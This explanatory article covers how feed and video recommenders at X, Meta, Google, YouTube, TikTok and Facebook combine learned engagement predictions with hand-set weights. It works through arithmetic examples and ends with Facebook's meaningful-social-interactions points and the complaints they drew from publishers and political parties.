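# Hand-set weights over learned predictors in feed and video ranking

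## How a feed turns predictions into one score

A feed is the scrolling list of posts or videos that appears when someone opens an app such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, X or Kuaishou, a large Chinese video service. Software picks some items from millions, scores each of them for that person, and shows the highest-scoring items first. Engineers call the scoring and sorting "ranking" and the software as a whole a "recommender system".

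Most large recommender systems compute the score in two layers. Machine-learned models first estimate what the person will do with each item, such as like it, reply to it, report it, or watch it for forty seconds. A short formula then multiplies each estimate by a weight, a number for how much that action counts, and adds up the results. Staff often choose the weights by hand, though some companies now have software learn them. There are perhaps a few dozen weights, while the models contain millions or billions of learned numbers, and no engineer can read off what any one of those does. The people in charge of a feed therefore have a few controls they can understand, but it isn't obvious how much control these give them over the whole system.

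### From millions of posts to a few hundred

The accurate models take too much computation to run on every post, so feeds rank posts in stages, each slower and more accurate than the last. When Twitter (now X) described its system in 2023, people were posting about 500 million tweets a day, and the software narrowed the pool to roughly 1,500 for each request. The system ran about 5 billion times a day and took under 1.5 seconds on average. Each run used 220 seconds of processor time, so many processors had to work at once.

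Candidates are posts or videos that the system has fetched as possible content for one person's feed but has not yet ranked. According to X's (2026) notes on the code it released in May, some of its candidates are recent posts by accounts the person follows, and the rest come from a search across the whole site. The search uses two neural networks (models with many adjustable numbers that engineers fit to past data). One network turns the person's history into a list of coordinates, the other does the same for every post, and the search returns the posts whose coordinates are closest to the person's. The company can compute the posts' coordinates ahead of time, so the search takes little computation. But the search is crude because, as Meta (2023) explains in its engineers' account of Instagram's Explore page, separate networks cannot use facts about this person and this item together, and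 those facts are usually the most powerful evidence.

Explore runs a light ranking model over thousands of candidates and a heavy model on only the best 100. Facebook (2021) described a similar funnel for its News Feed. Each person had more than 1,000 eligible posts per day on average, and a light model picked about 500 of them for the main scoring pass.

The final formula can only rank posts that retrieval has fetched, but it can also affect earlier stages. Instagram's engineers train the light model to predict which items the heavy stage will rank highest, so a change in the later ranking eventually changes which items the light model passes on. *SilverTorch* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a retrieval system at Meta that applies a combining formula even before ranking. The system, tested on a pool of 80 million items, first finds about 10,000 items, scores them with a network,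 and then uses the formula to choose the thousand or so that go on to ranking.

### Many estimates for each candidate

A predictor is a learned model, or one output of a learned model, that estimates how likely a person is to take some action on an item or how long they will watch it. Usually one network produces all the estimates at once. Twitter's network produced ten per post in 2023. X's current network produces fifteen, including likes, replies, reposts, shares, clicks, lingering on the post and following its author, as well as blocks, mutes and reports. In *Heterogeneous Ranking in Industrial-Scale Recommender Systems* (2026), Bai, Wu and colleagues count eleven for Google's Discover feed, which shows articles and videos from across the web, and sort them into signs of interest and signs of disinterest.

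Likes and replies are not quite what a company cares about. They are proxies, meaning measurable actions that stand in for something the company does not measure, such as whether a person was glad to see a post. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains why companies use them. A company may want contented users and advertising revenue, but nobody has a good way to measure how showing one post at one moment affects either, whereas likes and replies can be recorded for every post. A predictor of replies does not distinguish a delighted reply from a furious one.

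The networks have grown quickly. Twitter's had about 48 million parameters, or learned numbers. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, reports in *RankMixer* (2025) that it replaced a 16-million-parameter feed model with a one-billion-parameter model and compared the two live for eight months. Meta (2026) describes equipment for running ad-ranking models with around a trillion parameters.

Engineers call such a predictor opaque, or a black box, because they cannot state the rule it follows. They can and constantly do measure how well it works, often with a statistic called AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen item that people acted on than to one they ignored. (The billion-parameter ByteDance model improved AUC by 0.7%.) Narayanan illustrates this opacity with a much simpler technique from a film-recommendation contest that Netflix launched in 2006. Given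 only a table of who rated which film and how highly, the method works out a set of hidden attributes for the films, and matching tastes for the viewers, that roughly reproduce the table. One attribute may correspond to what people call comedy, but the method represents it only as a number, and naming it would not change the predictions.

The network that Bai and colleagues built for Discover contains several sub-networks, or "experts", and their tool, LENS, shows how much each expert contributes to each predicted action for web articles, videos and users' own posts. LENS also helps engineers notice when retraining has changed how the experts divide the work, but it does not explain why the network made any one prediction. Meanwhile, X has removed every "hand-engineered feature" (an input designed by staff) from its system, along with most hand-written rules. John Thickstun, a computer scientist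 at Cornell, argues in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that changes of this kind put decisions beyond the understanding of even the company's own engineers.

### Adding the predictions up

The formula that combines the predictions into one ranking score has many names. Meta's engineers call it the value model; X calls it the weighted scorer, and other sources write of a combination function, a ranking function or multi-task fusion. Its usual form is a plain sum:

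score = (weight 1 × prediction 1) + (weight 2 × prediction 2) + … + (weight k × prediction k)

A weight is the number by which the value model multiplies one prediction. X's weights are positive for likes, reposts and shares and negative for blocks, mutes and reports. (X published their values in 2023 and, according to a TechCrunch report that Slashdot carried, again in August 2026.)

Suppose post A has a 0.10 chance of a like from some person and a 0.002 chance of a reply, while post B has a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.010 chance of a reply. With a weight of 1 for a like and 5 for a reply, A scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 and B scores 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09, so A goes first. If staff raise the reply weight to 15, A scores 0.13 and B scores 0.19, and B goes first. The order flips where the two scores are equal:

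0.10 + 0.002w = 0.04 + 0.010w, which gives w = 0.06 / 0.008 = 7.5

Only the ratio between the weights affects the order, since doubling both leaves it unchanged. With a like weight of 1, a reply weight of 15 makes one expected reply count as much as fifteen expected likes. Changing a weight swaps two candidates only when it crosses a threshold. Moving the reply weight from 5 to 7 leaves A and B in the same order, but moving it from 7 to 8 swaps them. If A led B on both likes and replies, no positive weights would swap them. How much a given change reorders a feed therefore depends on how the learned predictions are spread across the candidates, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

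Facebook chose a sum "for simplicity and tractability". It also saw an advantage in how a sum treats actions a person rarely takes, because the predictions for those actions are near zero and barely affect that person's ranking. This holds only while the weight is modest. If post B has a 0.001 chance of being reported and reports have a weight of −100, the report term lowers B's score from 0.19 to 0.09, which puts it below A again. Companies that want rare actions to matter have to give them very large weights, so readers need to know the typical size of the prediction to judge a weight's effect.

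After computing the sum, the system applies multipliers to the whole score, such as a discount for posts from accounts the person does not follow. If B comes from such an account, any discount factor below about 0.68 puts A back in front even at a reply weight of 15 (with the reports left out). X adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the person does not follow, and also lowers the scores of further posts by an author who already appears, so that one author does not fill the screen. Explore has similar rules, such as one against showing the same author's posts in a row, and it can push down items that other models have marked as potentially harmful.

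Unlike multipliers, filters remove items outright. Before scoring, X drops duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen and posts by accounts they have blocked. After sorting the rest and taking the top of the list, it checks again for deleted posts, spam and gore. Meta's engineers say staff can adjust "literally hundreds" of settings in Explore, including how many items to fetch from each source. The value model's weights are a small part of that total.

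What a weight means also depends on calibration, the match between predicted and actual frequencies. If a predictor is well calibrated, about 2% of the items to which it assigns a 2% chance of a reply should get one. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a team from Kuaishou and several universities, point out in *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* that ranking models often get the order of items right and the absolute values wrong, because their training concentrates on order. Wrong values would do no harm in a system that ranked by a single prediction, but they distort a weighted sum of several. If the reply predictor doubles every estimate, its AUC stays the same because the order of its estimates does. But at a reply weight of 5, A now scores 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 and B scores 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14, so B goes first, just as it would with accurate predictions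 and a reply weight of 10.

When a predictor drifts out of calibration, the effective weights change even though the written weights don't. Any retraining can cause drift, and Explore's engineers can retrain their models every hour. To limit the problem, Google's Discover team trains its model to predict accurate probabilities and rank items correctly at the same time, and the Kuaishou team added a separate correction step to the company's video search.

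### Three questions about steering

Steering a feed means changing a weight and getting the intended result. "Result" can mean three things, and the same change may succeed in one sense but fail in another.

Changing a weight may not shift the mix of content in the intended direction, so companies run A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users a changed system and compare them with the rest. Before multipliers are applied, a higher reply weight can only help posts with higher reply predictions relative to posts with lower ones. But staff usually want more of a certain kind of content, and the learned predictors determine which kinds benefit. On Discover, according to Bai and colleagues at Google, articles mainly draw clicks, while users' own posts and sports match cards draw long viewing. Raising the weight on viewing time there to encourage thoughtful reading might well promote sports match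 cards instead.

The size of the movement is harder to guess than its direction. In 2023, Twitter's code showed that the system multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four. Narayanan warned in a separate Knight First Amendment Institute article against reading this as two to four times the reach. The gain could be smaller or larger, depending on the user and the tweet. Part of the reason is the feedback loop, where a ranker shapes what people see and do, then learns from that behaviour. A post that starts slightly higher collects more likes, which feed into the next round of predictions.

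Changing a weight can shift the mix of posts as planned and still not bring about the outcome the company wanted, because the weight acts on a proxy for that outcome. A Knight First Amendment Institute paper on social media feeds lists session length, engagement and return visits per day as typical targets. Facebook writes of "long-term value" for its users, which it tries to measure by asking them in surveys whether a post was worth their time. According to Narayanan, Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short run but lowered it over a year, so it would have chosen the wrong policy based on a test of a few weeks. He thinks A/B tests can't measure harms to society at large even in principle, because users in both groups live in the same society and any damage reaches them all.

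Opacity matters most when staff try to foresee the effect of the weights or explain it afterwards. The top layer is easy to explain. For any pair of posts, an engineer can print the predictions and weights and see that the reply term put B ahead of A. But the printout doesn't explain why the predictor gave B a 0.010 chance of a reply and A only 0.002. Staff may not need to know this to get the result they want. A team can try fifty settings on live users, keep the one with the best metrics, and end up with the mix and outcome it wanted without being able to explain why that setting won or predict whether it will still be the best after the next retraining.

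## YouTube's multitask ranker of 2019

YouTube once ranked videos by a single prediction. It later used many predictions and combined them with hand-set weights. Its engineers described the first design in a 2016 paper and the second in a 2019 paper. YouTube has changed its ranker since then, but the papers still show in unusual detail why a large company would want such weights and which decisions the weights leave to staff.

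### One prediction, measured in time

YouTube's early recommendations relied heavily on clicks. Cristos Goodrow, an engineer who had worked on the system for over a decade, illustrated the problem in a 2021 post for YouTube. A tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks on a promising thumbnail (the small picture that advertises a video) and finds somebody in a bedroom talking about the match, then clicks on another video and finds the same sort of thing. A ranker based on clicks would count both as successes. In 2012 YouTube began to use watch time as well. Views immediately fell by 20%, but the company kept the change. It also had a commercial reason to do so. In a post to video makers from that period, YouTube noted that the average household watched several hours of television a day and said the site had "a lot of growing to do".

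By 2016, YouTube's main ranking stage ordered videos by each person's predicted watch time. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes the target as "generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression", and the team kept adjusting it after A/B tests. An impression is one showing of a thumbnail to one person, and its expected watch time is the chance of a click multiplied by the average watch time after a click. A misleading thumbnail with a 10% chance of a click and 20 seconds of viewing has an expected watch time of 2 seconds, while an accurate one with a 4% chance and 200 seconds has 8.

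The engineers got this estimate by altering logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no events, which learns the odds of the event. If 20 of 1,000 impressions lead to clicks, the odds of a click are 20 to 980. YouTube's version counted each clicked impression in proportion to the time the person watched, and each unclicked impression once. If the 20 people watched for 300 seconds each, the odds become 6,000 to 980, or about 6.1, and the true average is 6 seconds per impression. In general, for N impressions of which k led to clicks, where Tᵢ is the viewing time after click i:

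odds = (T₁ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k) = E[T] / (1 − P) ≈ E[T] × (1 + P)

Here E[T] is the average watch time per impression and P = k/N is the share of impressions that led to a click. When P is small, the odds come out close to the watch time itself. (The trick would fail in an app that starts every video automatically, because P would be close to 1.)

Covington and colleagues tested the method on pairs of impressions from the same page, one clicked and one not. When the model scored the unclicked video higher, they counted the clicked video's watch time as error. A version of the model trained without watch time had a 4.1% larger error.

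This design needed no hand-set weight between clicks and minutes because it multiplied them. But it gave staff no way to favour a video that people were glad to have watched over an equally long one that they regretted. Covington and colleagues acknowledged that they rarely had direct evidence of satisfaction and instead modelled "noisy implicit feedback signals" (mostly clicks and viewing). Goodrow gave the example of staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. In April 2019 the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that YouTube was working on a measure called "quality watch time" but had not decided how it would work. The choice was important because the company used such measures to set staff pay as well as to design its software.

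### Separate predictions for engagement and satisfaction

That September, *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) described a ranker that predicted several kinds of behaviour at once. It ordered the suggestions that YouTube shows beside the video a person is watching. Several retrieval methods supplied a few hundred candidates. One, for example, found videos on the same topic as the current one, and another found videos that people often watched with it.

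Zhao and colleagues divide the predictions into engagement objectives, which cover clicks and watch time, and satisfaction objectives, which cover likes, ratings and dismissals of suggested videos. The network estimates a probability for yes-or-no actions such as likes. For quantities such as watch time, it estimates the amount, and training penalises the squared error. The network scores each candidate separately because comparing candidates in pairs or whole lists would have taken too much computation for each request, though it might have produced more varied suggestions.

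The usual design for predicting several objectives with one network is called a shared bottom. It passes all the inputs through common layers and splits only near the end, with a small branch for each objective. This saves computation, but when two objectives are largely unrelated, training the common layers for one can make them less useful for the other. For example, what makes someone click on a thumbnail may have little in common with what makes them like the video afterwards.

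YouTube's answer was a "multi-gate mixture of experts". Above one shared layer sit several small sub-networks, the experts, and every objective sees all of them. Each objective also has its own gate, a simple function that looks at the current person, video and context and decides how much of each expert's output to use. For objective k and input x, with experts f₁ to fₙ, the combined output is

fᵏ(x) = g₁ᵏ(x) × f₁(x) + … + gₙᵏ(x) × fₙ(x)

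The gate values g are positive and add up to 1. For a given candidate, the click gate might put 50% of its weight on expert 1, 40% on expert 2 and 10% on expert 3, while the like gate puts 90% on expert 3. Each objective's final branch turns its mixture of expert outputs into a prediction. Training adjusts the experts and gates together, and nobody assigns an expert a subject.

Zhao and colleagues plotted the gates and found that some engagement objectives shared several experts, while the satisfaction objectives mostly relied on the same few. An engineer can therefore see that likes and clicks use different parts of the network, but not what those parts respond to. LENS later showed a similar division for Google's Discover feed. In about 20% of cases, training on many machines at once produced a gate that gave most of the experts almost no weight. Randomly switching off each expert's contribution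 10% of the time during training fixed this.

### Removing the effect of position

People tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list. A network trained on those clicks without correction will mistake the effect of a video's position for the appeal of the video, then rank it high again. Hand-set weights can't fix this feedback loop because they multiply a click prediction that already combines the video's appeal with the advantage of its old position.

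Zhao and colleagues separated the two during training by adding a small side network, which they call a shallow tower. It receives the position at which the video appeared and the type of device, since position matters differently on different devices. Its output goes into the sum from which the model computes its prediction:

main network's estimate + side network's estimate for the position → predicted behaviour

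The side network can account for clicks a video got only because it was listed first, so the main network can learn how appealing the video is. When YouTube ranks new suggestions, it treats the position as missing. The engineers also hid the position in 10% of training examples so that the model would not rely on it too much.

YouTube's data showed the click rate falling steadily from the first position to the ninth. Part of that decline reflected relevance, because the old ranker had put the more relevant videos on top, so removing the decline entirely would have overcorrected. As the engineers expected, the side network learned a smaller boost for lower positions. They note that other biases remain in the data, including some that nobody has identified.

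### "Weighted multiplication"

The network produces separate predictions for each candidate. The ranker joins them with "a combination function in the form of weighted multiplication", whose weights are "manually tuned to achieve best performance on both user engagements and user satisfactions". The paper doesn't give the function's formula or the weights' values, or report who did the tuning or how often. One advantage it mentions is that having many predictions gives engineers "more knobs to tune at serving time", when the trained network is already answering requests.

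The phrase probably means that the score is a product in which each prediction has its weight as an exponent:

score = p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × … × pₖ^wₖ

If the weights were ordinary multipliers inside a product, they would multiply every candidate's score by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. Another possibility is that Zhao and colleagues were loosely describing the plain sum.

Both forms combine viewing time, which is measured in seconds, with probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that, for some viewer, video A has an expected watch time of 120 seconds and a 1% chance of a like, and video B has 90 seconds and a 4% chance. In a sum, the weight on likes converts them into the same units as watch time. With one point per second and w points per like, A scores 120 + 0.01w and B scores 90 + 0.04w, so B overtakes A when w passes 1,000. Setting w at 1,000 values one expected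 like at 1,000 seconds of viewing, or nearly 17 minutes.

In a product, A scores 120 × 0.01^w and B scores 90 × 0.04^w. B ranks higher when 4^w is greater than 120/90, which means w must be above about 0.21. The product needs no conversion from likes to seconds, and measuring time in minutes would divide every score by 60 without changing the order. The exponent sets how large a percentage loss of watch time a given percentage gain in the chance of a like can offset.

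Even perfect predictions of the 120 seconds and the 1% would not determine whether A or B should go first. That depends on how much viewing time to give up for a video that more people will like, and at YouTube in 2019 the engineers who tuned the weights decided this.

The choice between a sum and a product affects people differently. Someone who almost never presses "like" might have a 0.01% chance of liking A and a 0.04% chance of liking B. In a sum with w at 1,000, likes then add only 0.1 points to A and 0.4 to B, so A wins easily on watch time. Facebook saw this as a merit of sums. In a product, likes count for as much as they did before, because the ratio between the two chances is still four to one. But a product keeps the same order when a predictor doubles every estimate, the calibration error that distorted the sum in the earlier example.

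### What the live experiments measured

Zhao and colleagues ran A/B tests on YouTube, which then had 1.9 billion monthly users, to compare the expert design with shared-bottom networks. They measured engagement by the time people spent watching recommended videos and satisfaction by survey ratings. They estimated each model's computation by counting its multiplications. The changes below are relative to the smaller shared-bottom network.

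| Model | Multiplications | Engagement | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bottom, small | 3.7 million | baseline | baseline |
| Shared bottom, large | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
| 4 experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| 8 experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

With the same amount of computation, the experts did better on both measures. Size alone also helped, as the larger shared-bottom network achieved about three fifths of the eight experts' satisfaction gain.

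The paper reports the position correction's effect on engagement only. The side network raised engagement by 0.24%. Feeding position into the main network as an ordinary input, a common industry practice, lowered it by 0.07%. A third method, which trained the main network so that it could not rely on position, raised it by 0.01%.

All of these experiments changed the predictors, and none changed the weights alone, so the paper doesn't measure any gain from the weights. It also doesn't report whether the engineers retuned the weights for each new network, which would have added a small effect from the weights to the results. Still, the pattern in the table seems to come from better predictions. Once staff have tuned the weights well, changing them further should raise satisfaction only by lowering engagement, or the reverse. Better predictions can raise both, because the ranker finds more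 of the videos that people will both watch and like.

The survey ratings are the most valuable part of this evidence because they reflect what people thought of a video better than clicks do. They may not be fully independent of the training, since the network learns to predict ratings, among other behaviours.

### TikTok's formula

TikTok's version is a plain sum. In December 2021 the New York Times journalist Ben Smith described a leaked internal document, "TikTok Algo 101", which the company confirmed was authentic and said it had written to explain the system to non-technical employees. Gizmodo reprinted the formula:

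Plike × Vlike + Pcomment × Vcomment + Eplaytime × Vplaytime + Pplay × Vplay

The Times did not define the terms. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, interprets P as a predicted probability, E as an estimated amount of time, and V as the value TikTok places on each action. Under that interpretation, Vplaytime is a value per second and acts as a conversion rate, as the like weight does in the YouTube example.

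Suppose a video has a 5% chance of a like, a 0.5% chance of a comment, an expected playing time of 15 seconds and a 90% chance of being played. If the weights are 10 for a like, 20 for a comment, 0.1 for each second and 1 for a play, the score is 0.5 + 0.1 + 1.5 + 0.9 = 3.0. Half of the score comes from playing time, which has the smallest weight. Comments add only 0.1, even though their weight is the largest.

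The document calls the equation "highly simplified" and says the real one is much more complicated. It gives the ultimate goal as adding daily active users, which TikTok pursues by getting people to return and to stay longer. It also lists corrections outside the sum, such as a possible boost for creators whose videos a person has watched before and a penalty for topics they already saw that day. Another penalty applies to videos that explicitly ask viewers for likes. If likes get a video shown to more people, creators will ask for them, and a like becomes weaker evidence that the viewer enjoyed the video. TikTok's staff evidently preferred to penalize these videos rather than lower the value of every like.

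A reporter at Protocol found TikTok's formula, word for word, in a document that had circulated in China since that January and apparently described Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, according to Pixel Envy's *That Secret TikTok Document Obtained by the New York Times*. Douyin has since set up a public website about its recommendations, as Feng reported in *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure*. The company describes its score there as the predicted probability of an action times the action's value weight, according to Pandaily's *China's Next Wave*. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a short-video platform with over 400 million daily users that also scores videos by weighting predicted viewing duration, likes and shares.

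### Surveys, and weights that vary

YouTube has moved further towards asking viewers directly what they think of videos. Goodrow's post describes "valued watchtime", which counts the time spent on a video only if the viewer gives it four or five stars out of five in a survey. Few people answer surveys, so YouTube trained a model on the answers it has and uses it to predict how everyone else would have answered. It checks the predictions against real answers kept out of the training. Other video companies do much the same. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a system in use on a large short-video platform and compares it with two existing methods that fill in missing survey answers.

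A predicted survey answer is a better proxy than a like, but it still comes from an opaque model. The held-back answers show how well the model predicts people who fill in surveys, but not how well it predicts the many who never do, who may enjoy different things.

According to YouTube's current help pages, its two goals are to help each viewer find videos they want to watch and to maximise long-term satisfaction, and surveys help the system understand "satisfaction, not just watch time". Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, made a similar point in a 2025 interview. In Search Engine Journal's summary, *How YouTube's Recommendation System Works In 2025*, he says that watch time isn't everything, and that the device and the time of day affect what people see.

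In an interview that YouTube published on September 1, 2026, Beaupré said, "No metric on its own is a good indicator of value," according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. A person may sit through a long video waiting for a payoff that never comes, so the company uses surveys to separate time spent from time enjoyed. He also said that the signals are weighted differently for different people, and even for the same person at different times. Viewing time may mean more on a television, and a like or dislike may mean more on a phone, where the button is easier to reach.

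The varying weights Beaupré described are very different from a single set tuned by hand for everybody. Beaupré did not explain how YouTube arrives at them, though its engineers have worked on software that learns how to combine the predictions. YouTube has never published a weight for any signal, according to OutlierKit, which sells analysis tools to video makers. PPC Land points out that the interview included no supporting data and that a YouTube employee asked the questions.

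### Steering at YouTube

The best evidence on whether YouTube's staff can shift the mix of videos as they intend concerns demotions, which lower a video's ranking whatever the other predictions are. In 2019 YouTube began to demote "borderline" videos, such as conspiracy theories that come close to breaking its rules. Human evaluators judged a sample against written guidelines, and a model learned to extend their judgements to the whole site. Goodrow reports that in the United States this cut the watch time such videos got from recommendations to non-subscribers by 70%. An earlier demotion of tabloid-style videos raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. Those are the company's own figures, but a large effect is plausible because staff had a predictor of exactly what they wanted less of, whereas a weight on likes or watch time does not target a particular kind of video. Neither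 the 2016 nor the 2019 paper reports which kinds of video gained or lost when engineers changed a weight.

It is harder to tell whether viewers ended up better off. The 2019 survey gains are evidence that they were a little more satisfied, though the predictors produced those gains. The ranker has since begun using predicted survey answers as a signal, so a rise in predicted satisfaction is now weak evidence, and only new answers from real viewers can confirm that satisfaction rose. The older switch from clicks to watch time is also still disputed. *Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as unresolved whether watch time is the better proxy or whether it promotes videos that hold people's attention but that they don't value afterwards.

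Zhao and colleagues often found that improvements on recorded data failed to carry over to live users, and they recommended simpler models partly for that reason. Seven years later, Beaupré described hundreds of experiments running at any time and compared them to the switchbacks on a mountain road, where the direction of one stretch doesn't reveal where the road is going. Staff can look up what happened to an individual viewer. With the viewer's permission, his team examined the logs of someone who seemed to be missing a creator's new uploads, and found that YouTube had recommended the uploads 19 times without the viewer noticing.

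## Facebook's weights for meaningful social interactions

YouTube has never published its weights. Facebook didn't intend to publish its own, but in 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave more than 1,300 internal documents to Congress and the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and news organisations soon had copies. Journalists called the collection the Facebook Papers. Gizmodo has published part of it with the help of outside experts, and *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists the released documents.

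Many of the papers concern "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a measure Facebook introduced in January 2018 of how much people interact with each other on the platform. Staff gave each kind of interaction points, so that an emoji reaction was worth five likes and a substantial comment thirty. Over the next three years, they revised many of these weights because of what they saw in the feed.

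Most of the papers are posts and comment threads from Workplace, the company's internal version of Facebook. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of Facebook's integrity staff, who work on harmful content, warned that any employee could post about anything and that many writers had no part in the decisions they discussed. Haugen's lawyers blacked out most names, so readers often can't tell how senior a writer was. Launch announcements and test results are therefore better evidence than the surrounding arguments.

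### Why Facebook changed its goal

Comments, likes and reshares (posts that people pass on to their own friends) fell on Facebook during 2017. Personal posts had been falling for years despite the company's attempts to stop the decline. Hagey and Horwitz report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Wall Street Journal, September 2021) that staff feared people would eventually stop using the site. Teams suspected that professional video had crowded out posts by ordinary people, but a data scientist said in 2020 that they "never really figured out why metrics declined".

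In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, changed the goal he gave product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research which found that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. In a staff training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, and also gave a commercial reason for the change, that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

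### Points for each interaction

The News Feed team chose its new goal in November 2017 and wanted the weights ready by the end of the year. In a note dated December 21, staff recalled asking how, in little more than a month, they could use "rigorous research and science" to decide how much a like or a comment should count. Metz's CNN story *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* lists the weights they chose for the first half of 2018, and Hagey and Horwitz give almost the same list.

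| Interaction | Metz | Hagey and Horwitz |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 | 5 |
| Response to an event | 15 for an RSVP | 5 for a reply to an invite, 30 for an RSVP |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 | 30 |

A comment was significant if it contained at least five tokens (roughly words). A message or reshare also qualified if it included a photo or video. The two accounts differ only on events, perhaps because the reporters saw different versions of the metric.

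Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were. The multiplier was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers, so a significant comment from a stranger was worth 30 × 0.3 = 9 points.

Staff drew on a survey and existing user data to set the scale. The survey asked more than 69,000 people in five of Facebook's largest countries which feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. The existing data included experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, which staff used to estimate how many extra posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. The points thus reflected both what people found meaningful and what would get them to post again, at a time when people were posting less on Facebook.

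The scale didn't match the survey well. People told Facebook that whom they interacted with mattered more than how. But a significant comment was worth 30 times as much as a like, while a friend's interaction was worth only about three times as much as a stranger's, if friends had a multiplier of 1 (Metz doesn't give that figure). On that assumption, a stranger's five-word comment counted for more than a friend's "love" reaction. A plain reshare was worth five likes, although many users put a low value on having their posts reshared because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

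Jenna Burrell, the research director of the nonprofit Data & Society, told CNN that Facebook's research looked quite limited, since the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that a "significant amount" of internal and external research had gone into the metric and that the company had tested it three times, at various strengths, on some users before launch. She also denied that the metric was a "sea change", as Facebook had already used likes, comments and shares in ranking.

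### The metric and the ranking formula

The meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric counted what people had already done. Ranking happens before anyone has acted, so the value model has to use predictions. Press accounts often treat the metric's points and the ranking formula's weights as the same thing.

The December 2017 note sets points for the metric, and Hagey and Horwitz also describe a point system that Facebook used to measure its success. The title of a later memo, *Planned MSI Metric Changes in 2020*, refers to the metric too. In contrast, Merrill and Oremus (2021) write in the Washington Post story *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that the ranking algorithm itself treated a reaction as worth five likes. A December 2019 report supports their account. In it, a Facebook researcher complained that the company counted an angry face as four times as important as a like "for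 giving you more such content". *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), Facebook's public explanation of the formula, gives no numbers.

The two sets of numbers would be identical if Facebook had designed its ranker purely to raise the metric. The points that a post can expect to earn from one person's response are

expected points = 1 × P(like) + 5 × P(reaction) + 30 × P(significant comment) + …

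where P is the predicted chance of each action. This is the usual weighted sum, with the metric's points as the weights. Facebook's real formula also contained other terms, such as penalties for content that its models judged harmful, so some of the weights may have differed from the points.

Interactions with a post after somebody reshares it also count toward MSI, so a ranker that aims to raise MSI needs to predict them. Facebook's ranking included a term for this, called "downstream MSI". According to Hagey and Horwitz, it made a post more likely to appear in a person's feed if the system calculated that people were likely to comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares.

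Suppose a family photo has a 20% chance of a like from some person, a 2% chance of a reaction and a 0.6% chance of a significant comment. Its expected points are 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.18 = 0.48. A political post has half the chance of a like (10%), half the chance of a reaction (1%) and a 0.4% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.27. But the person has a 1% chance of resharing the political post and only a 0.1% chance of resharing the photo. If a reshare of either would bring in 60 points, the photo's total rises to 0.54 and the political post's to 0.87. The political post goes first, although this person is less likely to like it, react to it or comment on it. (The chances and the 60 points are invented.)

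### Complaints from publishers and parties

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the new ranking favoured divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed article called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the comments came from people who criticised BuzzFeed for writing it or argued with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles about animals and self-care were struggling. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

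BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had an interest in getting the change reversed. But Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously and wrote in a memo that their approach had "unhealthy side effects" on public content such as politics and news. That November a researcher checked posts that linked to BuzzFeed and found that those with more negative comments got more clicks. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers. The researcher warned that some publishers would do whatever was most profitable at their audience's expense.

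In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that political parties in several European countries had also complained to the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the 2018 change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers had heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. This is weaker evidence than the click study, because politicians have reasons to blame an algorithm for their own negative campaigning, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour. However, the parties were admitting to unflattering behaviour, which makes their accounts somewhat more credible.

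Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, which the company Constella Intelligence measured over the 15 months after clashes in Catalonia in the autumn of 2017. The clashes could explain that rise. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, thought Facebook used the word "healthy" as cover for reducing the spread of conservative posts. But he dated the decline of political videos to mid-2017, before Facebook had devised the new metric. Parscale says Facebook executives told him and other Republicans at a meeting in June 2018 that the changes were meant to counter misinformation.

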